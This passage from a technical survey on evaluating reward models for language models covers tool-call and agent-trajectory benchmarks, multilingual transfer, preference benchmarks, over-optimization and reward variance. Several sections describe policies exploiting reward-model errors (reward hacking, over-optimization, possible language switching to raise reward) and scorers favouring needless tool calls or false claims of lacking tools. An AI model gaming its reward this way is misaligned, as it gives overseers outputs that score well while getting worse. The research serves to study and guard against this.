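Agarwal and colleagues tested eight reward models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. They chose models that scored high on RewardBench and had an input format that supports tools, so general weakness or a missing format probably wouldn't explain poor results. Most still transferred poorly, and their results were inconsistent. All six LLM judges, by contrast, picked the correct tool call more than 80% of the time. Two specialists that the team had trained on tool calls, ToolRM-7B and ToolRM-14B, did best. Even the smallest specialist, with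 1.5 billion parameters, beat gpt-oss-120B, a judge about 80 times its size.

The gap between judges and reward models may partly reflect the method of comparison. A judge saw both calls side by side, with a checklist, while a reward model scored each call alone. That explanation doesn't help a user who needs a scorer for tool calls. The eight models are also not all independent, since they include URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B and what appears from its name to be a later version of the Skywork model on which URM was built.

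The specialists had an advantage too. Agarwal and colleagues trained them using wrong calls from 11 language models, and several of those models also produced 1,088 of the benchmark's 1,500 wrong calls, by the paper's counts. One model with only half a billion parameters produced 687. FC-RewardBench therefore mostly tests whether a scorer can recognize the mistakes of small models, many of which had appeared in the specialists' training data on other requests. A stronger policy may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

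Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the benchmark predicts practical results. They used 11 reward models to pick the best of 32 calls from each of six language models on five other sets of tasks. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the resulting task accuracy averaged 0.84. Three of the 11 were their own specialist models, which may account for part of the correlation. It is still some reason to use the benchmark for a first comparison of reward models.

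ToolRM-14B's gains were largest for weak policies. With a policy of 0.6 billion parameters, best-of-32 selection raised average accuracy on the five sets from 39.5% to 64.4%. But results on the Berkeley benchmark show that a gain in overall accuracy can hide a loss on one type of task. For Llama-xLAM-2-8b, a model specialized in tool calls, selection by ToolRM-14B raised overall accuracy from 71.14% to 72.52% but lowered accuracy on conversations with several turns from 67% to 61.62%. The other three xLAM models tested on that benchmark also lost accuracy on these conversations, while the five general-purpose Qwen3 models gained.

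ToolRM-14B also increased errors on requests that none of the available tools could meet. In an error count for one Qwen3 model, these errors rose from 185 to 210, although total errors fell from 742 to 573. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the scorer tends to favor making a call even when none is appropriate. FC-RewardBench could not have revealed this, because every item in it has a correct call. Anyone basing a validity statement on this benchmark should say that the evidence covers choosing between calls but not deciding whether to make one.

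Specialized training data also helped in a separate project with the same name, *ToolRM* (2026). Training on 30,000 preference pairs about tool use raised accuracy in pairwise judgments by up to 17.94% for models with four and eight billion parameters.

### Whole agent trajectories

An agent often makes a series of tool calls, reading the results and changing its plan as it goes. The full record of the user's and agent's messages, the calls and the results is called a trajectory. A trajectory can be bad even if every call in it is valid, for example if the agent books the original flight after the user has changed the date.

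*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested scorers on such records with Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of trajectories in which both members of a pair share the same user request and tools. About 70% of the trajectories are unaltered runs by agents. The team made the others by introducing mistakes, some through small edits to otherwise good trajectories. The pairs cover complex planning, recovery from tool errors, refusal of harmful requests, and requests for which the tools are irrelevant or unavailable.

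The table gives accuracy for three LLM judges and three reward models that output a number. The average covers seven groups of pairs, four of which concern planning.

| Scorer | Kind | Hard planning, several turns (73 pairs) | Error recovery (361) | Safety refusal (51) | Irrelevant or unavailable tools (275) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Reward model | 65.03% | 69.78% | 58.53% | 66.91% | 69.21% |
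| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | Reward model | 61.44% | 75.35% | 56.86% | 65.45% | 66.46% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 49.08% | 49.26% | 54.90% | 56.85% | 52.78% |
| Qwen-Plus | LLM judge | 68.77% | 73.75% | 55.88% | 63.73% | 69.96% |
| GPT-5 | LLM judge | 45.82% | 69.39% | 84.80% | 69.73% | 68.54% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | LLM judge | 64.66% | 74.93% | 40.69% | 57.82% | 66.75% |

The best scorer averaged just under 70%, where guessing gives 50%. A reward model with 70 billion parameters nearly matched the best judge, but larger models did not always do better. The 27-billion-parameter model scored close to guessing and well below one with eight billion.

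The average scores hide large differences between tasks. GPT-5 was by far the best at recognizing a proper refusal but scored below chance on the hard planning pairs. Qwen3-30B was the best judge of error recovery but had the lowest score on refusals. A team choosing a safety overseer by average score would have picked Qwen-Plus, which scored 55.88% on the only group of pairs relevant to safety.

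With only 51 refusal pairs, though, pure guessing would often score anywhere from 36% to 64%. All nine reward models that Wang and colleagues tested, three of them generative, fall within that range, and so does Qwen3-30B. The results can't be used to rank the reward models, but they support the claim that nobody has shown these reward models to work on refusals, and they show that GPT-5 does much better than guessing.

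Accuracy also varied with length, staying fairly stable up to about 4,000 tokens and falling sharply beyond 32,000, where several scorers did worse than guessing. LLM judges lost the most accuracy, probably because they have to read both trajectories at once. The longest trajectories in the set have under 30,000 tokens, so few pairs can exceed 32,000, and the size of the drop is uncertain. But the longest trajectories do exceed the 16,384-token maximum that Skywork recommends for its V2 models, a mismatch that a tester can spot from the model card alone.

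Wang and colleagues also read through the judges' mistakes and found that some judges preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls over agents that answered directly. This resembles ToolRM's bias toward making a call. Others gave credit for repeating a failed call unchanged. In safety cases, judges sometimes favored an agent that claimed to lack the right tools over one that refused on principle.

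The labels came from language models. Three models scored each trajectory, and another check confirmed which trajectory in each pair was better. Two people judged 291 of the pairs, and their agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was between 0.71 and 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This shows people can judge the pairs consistently, but it doesn't measure how often they agreed with the labels. Some apparent errors by the scorers being tested may therefore be errors in the benchmark.

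### Step scores on longer solutions

In other experiments, reward models had more success outside the tasks on which they were trained. These experiments also help to explain why transfer fails in some cases.

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of reward model using the same base models and data. Two were outcome reward models and two were process reward models. In each pair, one produced a number directly and the other was generative.

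In mathematics, the process model that produced numeric scores beat the corresponding outcome model, as in earlier research. Across the 14 MMLU-Pro categories, that advantage disappeared. The generative process model fell behind the others, while the generative outcome model did best overall and had no notable weak subject. A tester should therefore not assume that the best kind of scorer in mathematics will also be the best elsewhere.

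Lee and colleagues attribute much of this to the length of solutions. Suppose a process reward model wrongly rejects 3% of correct steps, independently of one another, and rejects a solution if it rejects any step. A correct solution with five steps is accepted 86% of the time, but one with 30 steps is accepted only 40% of the time. More generally, Lee and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about how errors vary and how closely they are related, the squared error of a process model, measured on a logarithmic scale, grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. For outcome models, it stays below a fixed limit.

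Process models also tend not to recognize when a solution recovers from a mistake. In their training data, every step after the first mistake counts as wrong, but a language model may notice its mistake and still reach the right answer. This happened in 15.3% of the solutions in ProcessBench, a mathematics test with human labels for each step, and the process models did particularly badly on those solutions. The mathematics scorers' apparent lack of legal or medical knowledge may therefore partly be trouble with longer or less orderly solutions. A tester can separate these causes by reporting results by length as well as by subject.

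Like VersaPRM, all four scorers trained on MMLU-Pro questions, so Lee and colleagues also tested them on three other sets: GPQA-Diamond (graduate science), MedQA (medicine) and LEXam (law). The generative outcome model did best on the science questions. On medicine and law, both generative models clearly beat the other two. These tests are better evidence of transfer than a second sample from MMLU-Pro would be, because the questions came from elsewhere. But the training data already included law and health, so the medical and legal results show transfer to new exams within familiar subjects. Those two tests also used solutions from only two small language models, because the other models' solutions were worse than random guessing.

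Training on other subjects also helped, mainly for the two models that produced a number directly. When Lee and colleagues trained and tested each scorer on the same single category, these two did much worse than versions trained on all 14 categories. The generative models did only slightly worse, and sometimes better, but they were slower. The generative outcome model took 0.0571 seconds per solution, over 100 times as long as the models that produced a number directly.

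### Giving the scorer a reference answer

A reward model transfers more easily if scoring requires less knowledge of the subject. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave a generative reward model the question, the last step of the response and a reference answer written by an expert. The model only had to decide whether the response matched the reference. This requires some understanding of the subject, because correct answers can be worded differently, but far less than solving the problem does.

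One team trained a scorer with seven billion parameters on 160,000 verdicts from a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They used the scorer to train policies by reinforcement learning and compared these with policies trained on a simple rule, which checked whether the response contained the reference answer. In one comparison, on college exam questions from at least 48 subjects, the policy trained with the scorer outscored the one trained on the rule by 1.1 points in science and engineering, 1.1 in the social sciences, 3.4 in applied fields and 5.9 in the humanities.

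The scorer also helped on two datasets that were not in its training data. On NaturalReasoning, the policy reached 39.8% with the scorer and 29.4% with the rule. On WebInstruct, it reached 44.0% with the scorer and 33.9% with the rule. The 2026 version of *Crossing the Reward Bridge* reports strong results on seven benchmarks outside the training data.

This is the widest transfer in the studies discussed here, but the baseline was weak. Su, Yu and colleagues found that only 45.4% of the questions from mixed subjects had a single numerical answer that a rule could check. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also both taught the scorer and graded the final policies, so any errors the two models shared could have inflated the grades. GPT-4o's verdicts agreed closely with Qwen's, which makes this less of a worry.

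These results cover only scoring with a reference answer, so having one is part of the scorer's domain of validity. A university could test the model on its own exam questions because it has an answer key. The results don't show how well the model would score a chatbot's answers to new questions from the public, which have no key.

### Transfer between kinds of judgment

Training on one task can also make a reward model worse at another. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained generative reward models from a seven-billion-parameter language model to choose between two responses. Training on mathematics alone raised accuracy on RewardBench's code pairs from 86.79% to 91.57%, but lowered accuracy on safety pairs from 71.89% to 68.92%. Checking code, like checking mathematics, involves working through steps to find an error. Safety judgments depend on what the user intends and when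 a refusal is appropriate, which may be why the mathematics training did not help with them.

Adding safety data to the mixture raised safety accuracy to 82.16% but lowered mathematics accuracy from 93.96% to 92.62%. Su, Pan and colleagues tried to avoid such trade-offs by training a specialist for each of the three areas and combining them in one model. The combined model writes its own judgments, and the specialist for the relevant area supplies a training signal for every token. Over 12 sets of test pairs, the combined model averaged 79.49%, about the same as the specialists in their own areas (79.11%), compared with 65.51% for the untrained model.

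The reward model's advantage was much smaller outside mathematics, code and safety. On ordinary chat it scored 60.98%, compared with 59.43% for the untrained model and 58.14% for a model trained on all three areas at once. So a strong average across those areas was a poor predictor of performance on chat.

On creative writing, the combined model beat the one trained on the mixture by 5.30 points at picking the best of several responses, but it did worse at choosing between two, scoring 64.96% against 67.72%. A team that plans to use a reward model for best-of-N should therefore test it on groups of responses as large as those it will score in use, even if a published pairwise result already covers the right subject.

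## Testing a reward model on other languages and other people's preferences

Developers train most reward models on English, so someone who needs scores for Turkish or Korean text often has to use an English one. Its scores can be good enough to improve a policy, but they may be less accurate than they are for English text, and they may reflect the preferences of people quite unlike the product's users.

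### Where reuse across languages worked

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained reward models in one language and used them on policies that wrote in another. For summarization, they had human ratings of summaries in English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and tried every pairing of the six. For dialogue, they had ratings of conversations in English, Spanish and Russian. They then compared each policy's output after reinforcement learning or best-of-N selection with its output before, so a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. People who reported native or advanced language skills judged a sample of these comparisons, though only for policies writing in English or Spanish.

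After reinforcement learning with a reward model from another language, the new summaries won between 58.7% and 66.2% of the comparisons. With a reward model from the same language, they won 61.4% in English and 62.7% in Spanish. The reward model from another language did better in eight of the ten pairings. However, each percentage comes from 250 comparisons and has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the safest conclusion is that changing the language did little harm.

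The dialogue results are more mixed. The win rate above 70% in the paper's abstract comes from a Spanish reward model applied to English dialogue (71.4%). Developers are more likely to need the reverse, but an English reward model applied to Spanish dialogue won only 52.0% of comparisons. The Spanish reward model did little better on Spanish dialogue, at 56.4%. With about 100 comparisons in each case, neither Spanish result is clearly different from 50%.

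The borrowed models' success is surprising because they were usually worse at predicting human ratings. In five of the six summarization languages, the most accurate reward model was the one trained in that language. In German, it was right 71.0% of the time, against 62.2% for the English one. Yet when an LLM judge compared German summaries chosen by best-of-64, the English reward model's choices had a win rate of 56.4% and the German model's 52.3%. Wu and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit words that a same-language reward model overrates, whereas a policy writing in German rarely uses the words that an English model overrates. Their evidence is weak, because word counts explained 65% of the variation in scores when the languages matched and 63% when they didn't.

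All six languages have plenty of training text. Wu and colleagues expect less transfer for tasks that depend on culture and warn that the pattern could differ for languages with less data.

### English data against translated data

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*. They machine-translated 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained two three-billion-parameter reward models on each version, one from a Llama model and one from a Qwen model. They tested these on Multilingual RewardBench, their own translation of RewardBench into the same four languages.

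The English-trained models had higher average accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 2.6 to 6.0 points. In Korean, for example, the English-trained Llama model scored 71.6% and the Korean-trained one 67.3%. Hong and colleagues summarize the advantage as 3–4%.

Much of the advantage came from the reasoning category. In Chinese, the English-trained Llama model led by 26.7 points on reasoning but trailed by 14.0 on ordinary chat. The Chinese-trained models have the higher average across the remaining categories with both Llama and Qwen. A team building a Chinese chatbot could therefore choose the wrong model if it relied on the overall average.

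To explain the transfer, Hong and colleagues looked at the models' internal representations, the lists of numbers (vectors) into which a network turns a text. They gave each reward model the same passage in five languages, stacked the five resulting vectors into a matrix, and calculated

f = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅),

where σ₁ to σ₅ are the matrix's singular values, from largest to smallest. If all five vectors were identical, f would be 1. If they were equally long and at right angles to one another, f would be 0.2. A rise in f during training therefore means that the model has begun to represent the languages more alike and has lost some of the distinctions between them. The English-trained models stayed closest to their base models on this measure, and the Korean-trained ones moved furthest toward 1. Hong and colleagues argue that the base models already represent all five languages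 well, and that training on English disturbs this least.

The explanation fits the accuracy results, but the English data were also the only data that had not been translated. Translation errors could have damaged both the representations and the accuracy. Wu and colleagues used ratings from people reading each language, and in their results the same-language models were usually more accurate. English data may therefore be better than translated data but no better than preferences collected in the language itself.

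Hong and colleagues also used the reward models to label training data for a larger policy. An LLM judge rated the policies trained on the English model's labels at least as highly as those trained on the target-language model's labels, with a tie in Chinese.

### What reward models lose outside English

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated 2,869 pairs from RewardBench into 22 other languages and compared accuracy with the English original. LLM judges lost about three points on average. Reward models that output a number lost more than eight, and the worst of them lost over 13.

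The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the scorers, in six of the languages. The averages cover all 22.

| Scorer | Kind | Average | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic | Greek | Hindi | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | 83.5 | 84.7 | 83.1 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | LLM judge | 76.6 | 77.6 | 75.3 | 76.4 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 75.0 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Reward model | 76.2 | 79.8 | 79.0 | 76.7 | 73.3 | 72.9 | 64.0 |
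| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | Reward model | 70.5 | 75.4 | 72.0 | 70.4 | 60.5 | 60.9 | 70.3 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B RM | Reward model | 66.9 | 74.8 | 65.7 | 61.9 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 57.2 |

Gemma and URM have almost the same average across the 22 languages, but Gemma varies by less than four points and URM by almost 16. Reward models tend to do better in languages with more training text, though this trend predicts any one model's results poorly. URM does worst in Hebrew, where BTRM performs at its usual level, while in Greek BTRM does much worse than URM. A developer therefore can't use one reward model's results to tell which languages another will handle badly.

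The losses also depend on the task. The ten highest-scoring models lost an average of 6.2 points on ordinary chat, 5.6 on hard chat, 6.0 on safety and 2.3 on reasoning. The loss on reasoning is probably smallest because many of the reasoning pairs consist of code, which reads much the same in any language. URM lost 20.8 points on ordinary chat but only 3.4 on safety.

Gureja and colleagues added a separate translation test, in which a reward model picks the better of two translations and human ratings determine the correct answer. On English-to-German pairs, URM picked the better translation 92% of the time when the two differed widely in quality and 60% of the time when they were close. Each figure comes from 100 pairs.

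Translation can also make a label wrong, which would count unfairly against the scorers. Gureja and colleagues had speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish check a sample of the labels. The speakers agreed with 80% to 87% of them at first, and with 94% to 98% after the researchers filtered and corrected the pairs. The researchers did not run this check in the other languages. But GPT-4 Turbo scored 82.4% on the Hebrew pairs, so most of them must have remained answerable, and URM's low score on them is probably due to a weakness in URM.

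### How both findings can be true

Hong and colleagues compared reward models trained on different data within a given language, while Gureja and colleagues tested the same reward model across languages. An English-trained model can be the best one available for Korean and still perform much worse in Korean than in English.

Besides training their own reward models, Hong and colleagues tested existing ones, including ArmoRM-8B, which scored 90.4% in English and 71.5% in Korean, making about three times as many errors in Korean. Its Korean accuracy was still close to that of their own English-trained model and higher than that of their Korean-trained one. A Korean developer choosing among these models would have good reason to use ArmoRM, but not to quote its English accuracy.

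Another reason the win rates from Wu and colleagues are compatible with large losses is that they measure improvement over a policy that had not yet used any reward model. Even a mediocre reward model can produce such an improvement if its errors are not all in the same direction.

Reward models may transfer even less well to languages with little text. *Relic* (2025) reports that reward models trained on widely used languages are often unreliable on low-resource Indic languages. *mR3* (2025) describes research on multilingual reward models as highly limited.

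### Accurate rankings with shifted scores

The tests so far measure whether a reward model ranks two responses correctly. A model can do this well in every language and still give one language higher scores than another. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four reward models the same prompts and responses in 23 languages. English had the lowest average score, while Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew were among the highest. Languages with less web text tended to get higher scores, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between the amount of text and the score.

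The Bradley-Terry loss leaves a constant free for each prompt, and the language is part of the prompt, so scores can shift from one language to another. It is less clear why the shift favors languages with less data. Zhou and colleagues found that scores rise with the model's uncertainty about the text, but this did not explain all of the difference between languages.

Changing the language can greatly affect which responses pass a cutoff. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B ordered 93% of safety pairs correctly in English and 87% in Ukrainian. With one cutoff for all languages, 23% of the English responses passed, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones. For a prompt asking why free speech leads to hate speech, the worse of the two responses agreed with that premise. That response scored −4.51 in English, below the cutoff, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

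This shift doesn't affect best-of-N when all the candidates are in one language, but it would make a filter for multilingual training data keep too many responses in the favored languages. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a policy in reinforcement learning might raise its reward by switching languages, a possible implication of their results that they did not observe.

### Whose preferences the scores predict

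When Gureja and colleagues checked their labels, most disagreements were about safety pairs in which a speaker had chosen a helpful but harmful response over a refusal. They treated these choices as annotation errors and updated the labels after conferring with the speakers. This is reasonable for a test of refusals, but it means the final labels reflect a safety policy as well as the speakers' initial preferences.

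*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) examined which demographic groups' opinions seven open reward models from 2023 match most closely. Yang took multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys, converted each model's scores for the possible answers into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 groups. How closely the scores matched people's answers overall depended mostly on the model, but the ranking of the groups was much more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. The best-matched groups included people from the American South and people with less formal education. Yang found no evidence that instructions in the prompt could correct the differences.

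The survey results show that a reward model's average agreement with people can hide consistent differences between groups. But survey answers are very different from the chat responses these models learned to score, so the results can't show which groups would like a policy trained with the models.

### Preferences stated in the prompt

People also differ in what they want from an answer. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models account for these preferences when the prompt makes them clear. The benchmark has 1,097 items covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each item, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four versions of the prompt, each making a different response the right choice. In one item about armed robbery, a request for a precise legal definition calls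 for a terse, formal response, while a request from someone running a safety workshop for teenagers calls for a longer, casual one.

Under this design, a reward model that favors the same style for every prompt does no better than chance. If it always favored the formal response, it would be right for one of the four prompts, a best-of-four accuracy of 25%. Its accuracy on pairs would be 50%, because every pair appears once with each response as the right answer.

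Of the 24 scorers tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest pairwise accuracy, at 69.97%. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, which ranked all four responses at once, had the highest best-of-four accuracy, at 49.27%. The much smaller Skywork model came within 0.11 points of that. When choosing among four responses, the best scorers therefore picked a wrong one about half the time, although the prompt indicated what the user wanted.

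Language models wrote all the prompts and responses in RMGAP, and people inspected only a fifth of the items. Zhou and Li tested only English and did not check whether a reward model with a higher score leads to a better policy.

### Preferences that the prompt leaves out

Often the prompt doesn't reveal what the user wants. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions on arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and with a list of points that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that covered these points and one that avoided them. Human raters scored how well the responses met the user's wishes, and the averages were about 4.9 out of 5 for responses that covered the points and 1.5 for those that avoided them.

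Gemini-3-Flash was also the most accurate scorer, at 72.4% to 75.9% across the three subjects. The best reward model that outputs a number, InternLM2 7B, was 66.0% to 75.0% accurate. In the main test, the scorers saw the question and the responses but nothing about the user. They could beat the 50% expected from guessing only because many people want similar things, or because the two responses differed in other ways.

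The responses did differ in other ways. Raters scored the preferred responses 4.89 to 4.97 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30 to 4.55. A simple classifier that saw only the frequencies of common words such as "the" and "of" identified the preferred response with 61% to 65% accuracy. Ma and colleagues regard this as low enough to rule out reliance on style, but some of the reward models were no more accurate.

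When Gemini-3-Flash also received the list of wishes, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. A high result was likely because it had written the responses from the same lists, but the size of the increase suggests that the scorers mainly lacked information about the user. Adding the user's past questions to the input lowered accuracy. When a separate model first turned those questions into a list of likely wishes, accuracy recovered most of the loss and sometimes rose above its original level.

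Ma and colleagues then checked whether accuracy on the benchmark predicts practical results. They used six reward models with a small policy, first to choose the best of 16 responses and then for reinforcement learning. An LLM judge graded the output against each user's wishes. The table gives averages over the three subjects, with the judge's grades multiplied by 100. Without a reward model, the policy's grade was 13.6.

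| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Grade, best-of-16 | Grade, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 22.6 | 33.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 68.5% | 18.7 | 14.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 1B | 66.9% | 19.0 | 16.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 3B | 66.8% | 18.9 | 9.3 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 17.9 | 7.7 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 21.9 | 32.9 |

The benchmark picked out the best reward model, but the model it rated least accurate came second in both best-of-16 and reinforcement learning. The benchmark's rank correlation with practical results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Two older benchmarks of personal preference did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. Ma and colleagues overstate their results when they call their benchmark a faithful predictor. With only six models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically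 significant at the 5% level. They also ran reinforcement learning without the usual penalty for moving far from the starting model, which may be why two of the reward models made the policy worse.

### What to test before writing "multilingual" or "human preferences"

A developer who wants to call a reward model multilingual should test it in every language listed on its card, on the tasks it will score in that language. Translated pairs allow a direct comparison with English if native speakers check the labels. Translated pairs will miss problems that don't arise in English, such as the wrong level of politeness in Korean, so the test also needs prompts and responses originally written in each language. With 400 pairs and an accuracy near 80%, the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus four percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a weakness as large as URM's in Hebrew,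 but not to rank languages that differ by two points.

The developer can detect a shift in scores between languages by scoring the same content in every language, then comparing the average scores and the share of responses that would pass a common cutoff. Accuracy on pairs won't reveal this shift. The check matters even if the developer only plans to use best-of-N, because people who download the model may use it as a filter.

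Developers should say that a reward model predicts "human preferences" only if they have labels from people like the intended users. If a language model supplied the training labels, they should first collect a test set labeled by people. If the users include several distinct groups, developers should report accuracy for each group, along with how often its members agree with one another. An accuracy of 68% is respectable if two members of the group agree on 70% of pairs, but poor if they agree on 90%.

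If the product lets users say how they want their answers, the developer should also test the reward model on the same responses under opposite requests, as Zhou and Li did. Real requests from the product's users would test this better than invented ones.

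## Testing a reward model with the policy it will train

A reward model can rank the responses in a test set correctly and still train a bad policy, because reinforcement learning moves the policy toward responses that the reward model scores too highly. These responses, such as confident answers with invented references, may have been too rare in the test set to affect the accuracy figure.

Training can quickly move a policy's outputs outside the range of the reward model's training data. In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) found that this happened within a few hundred updates when they trained a video generator against a fixed reward model. The scores stayed high while picture and motion quality got worse. Anyone who plans to train a policy with a reward model therefore needs evidence about how the reward model behaves on that policy's outputs.

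### Over-optimization

Over-optimization occurs when a policy's score keeps rising while its real quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's reward model, which they called the "gold" model, in place of human labelers. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. Then they optimized a policy against each small model and tracked the gold model's score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-N sampling.

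They measured how far the policy had moved with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same responses. Its unit is the nat. For best-of-N the distance follows from N alone:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

Sampling 16 answers gives 1.8 nats, and sampling 1,000 gives 5.9. With d = √KL, the gold score R followed two simple curves:

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-N,

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

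α sets the early gain, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce it. Both coefficients depend on the reward model, and a larger reward model gives a higher peak. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = exp(α/β − 1).

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-16 gives a gold score of 0.90. The score peaks at 1.00 at about 150 samples and falls to 0.66 by 60,000 samples. A tester who stopped at 16 samples would not see the decline.

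Reinforcement learning usually moves the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-N does. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty on this distance, it grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while in best-of-N it grows only with the logarithm of N. The distances are not directly comparable, because reinforcement learning needs a larger distance for the same improvement. Still, a good best-of-16 result is weak evidence about a long training run.

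The conditions in this experiment were favorable because the small reward models learned from the policy's own responses and the labels contained no human disagreement. Over-optimization can therefore occur without a scope mismatch, and a borrowed reward model is likely to start with additional errors.

Random noise in the scores would not by itself explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the errors are independent of quality and roughly bell-shaped, choosing higher-scoring responses still improves quality on average, but by less than the scores rise. A decline suggests another kind of error, such as one that grows as responses become more unusual.

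Newer methods have the same problem. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical questions earned reward for meeting written grading criteria. Its score on a separate test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall occurs in direct preference optimization, which uses no separate reward model.

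### The spread of scores

Training can also fail because the policy learns too slowly. A policy-gradient algorithm, the usual kind in RLHF, samples responses and makes those with above-average scores more likely. If a reward model gives four responses 1.01, 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98, its ranking may be perfect, but the differences are too small to change the policy much at each update.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance, the variance of the scores that one policy's responses to one prompt receive. It equals half the average squared gap between two sampled responses:

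Var = ½ E[(r(x, A) − r(x, B))²].

Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes neither the variance of those scores nor the training loss. But multiplying every score by 10 raises the variance a hundredfold without adding information, so testers should put reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount. The bound scales as the average variance to the power −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes it ten times higher, however accurate the reward model is. But best-of-N uses only the reward model's ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

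The team's main experiment used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, to supply the true preferences. They trained five reward models for a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, varying how many of the training prompts were paired with the policy's own responses. The rest were paired with responses from UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset. They made a sixth reward model by reducing the spread of ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

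| Prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Squeezed ArmoRM scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

An ordinary benchmark uses responses from other models, so it would rank the fifth-row model highest among the five trained reward models, even though that model was the least accurate on the responses it would have to score in training. Razin and colleagues report that reward models of this type were ineffective for training policies and tended to cause reward hacking. The squeezed model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did.

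After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including one built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation may not hold in general. Accuracy also matters more as training goes on. With the imperfect reward models, the true reward leveled off sooner and could fall.

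A second experiment trained policies from two model families with four public reward models. The best reward model to train with depended on the policy. RM-Gemma-2B's scores had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised those scores the most, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much.

### Best-of-16 and reinforcement learning on RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues checked whether scores on RewardBench 2 predict results in both uses. For best-of-N, they had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses from one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its average result was 0.87. A developer choosing a reward model for best-of-N can therefore use the benchmark to make a shortlist.

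They chose this policy partly because it is weak. Stronger policies answered so many of the questions correctly that the choice among 16 responses mattered less, and results on different tasks no longer correlated well. The 0.87 may therefore be too high for a strong policy on easy tasks.

For reinforcement learning, they trained the same policy with each of 17 reward models and averaged its results over nine tasks. Before this training, its average was 54.1. The table groups the reward models by how well they matched the policy and its training prompts. The two result columns use different sets of tasks, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

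| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base model, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu base model, matching prompts, deliberately spoiled | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu base model, other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base model | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

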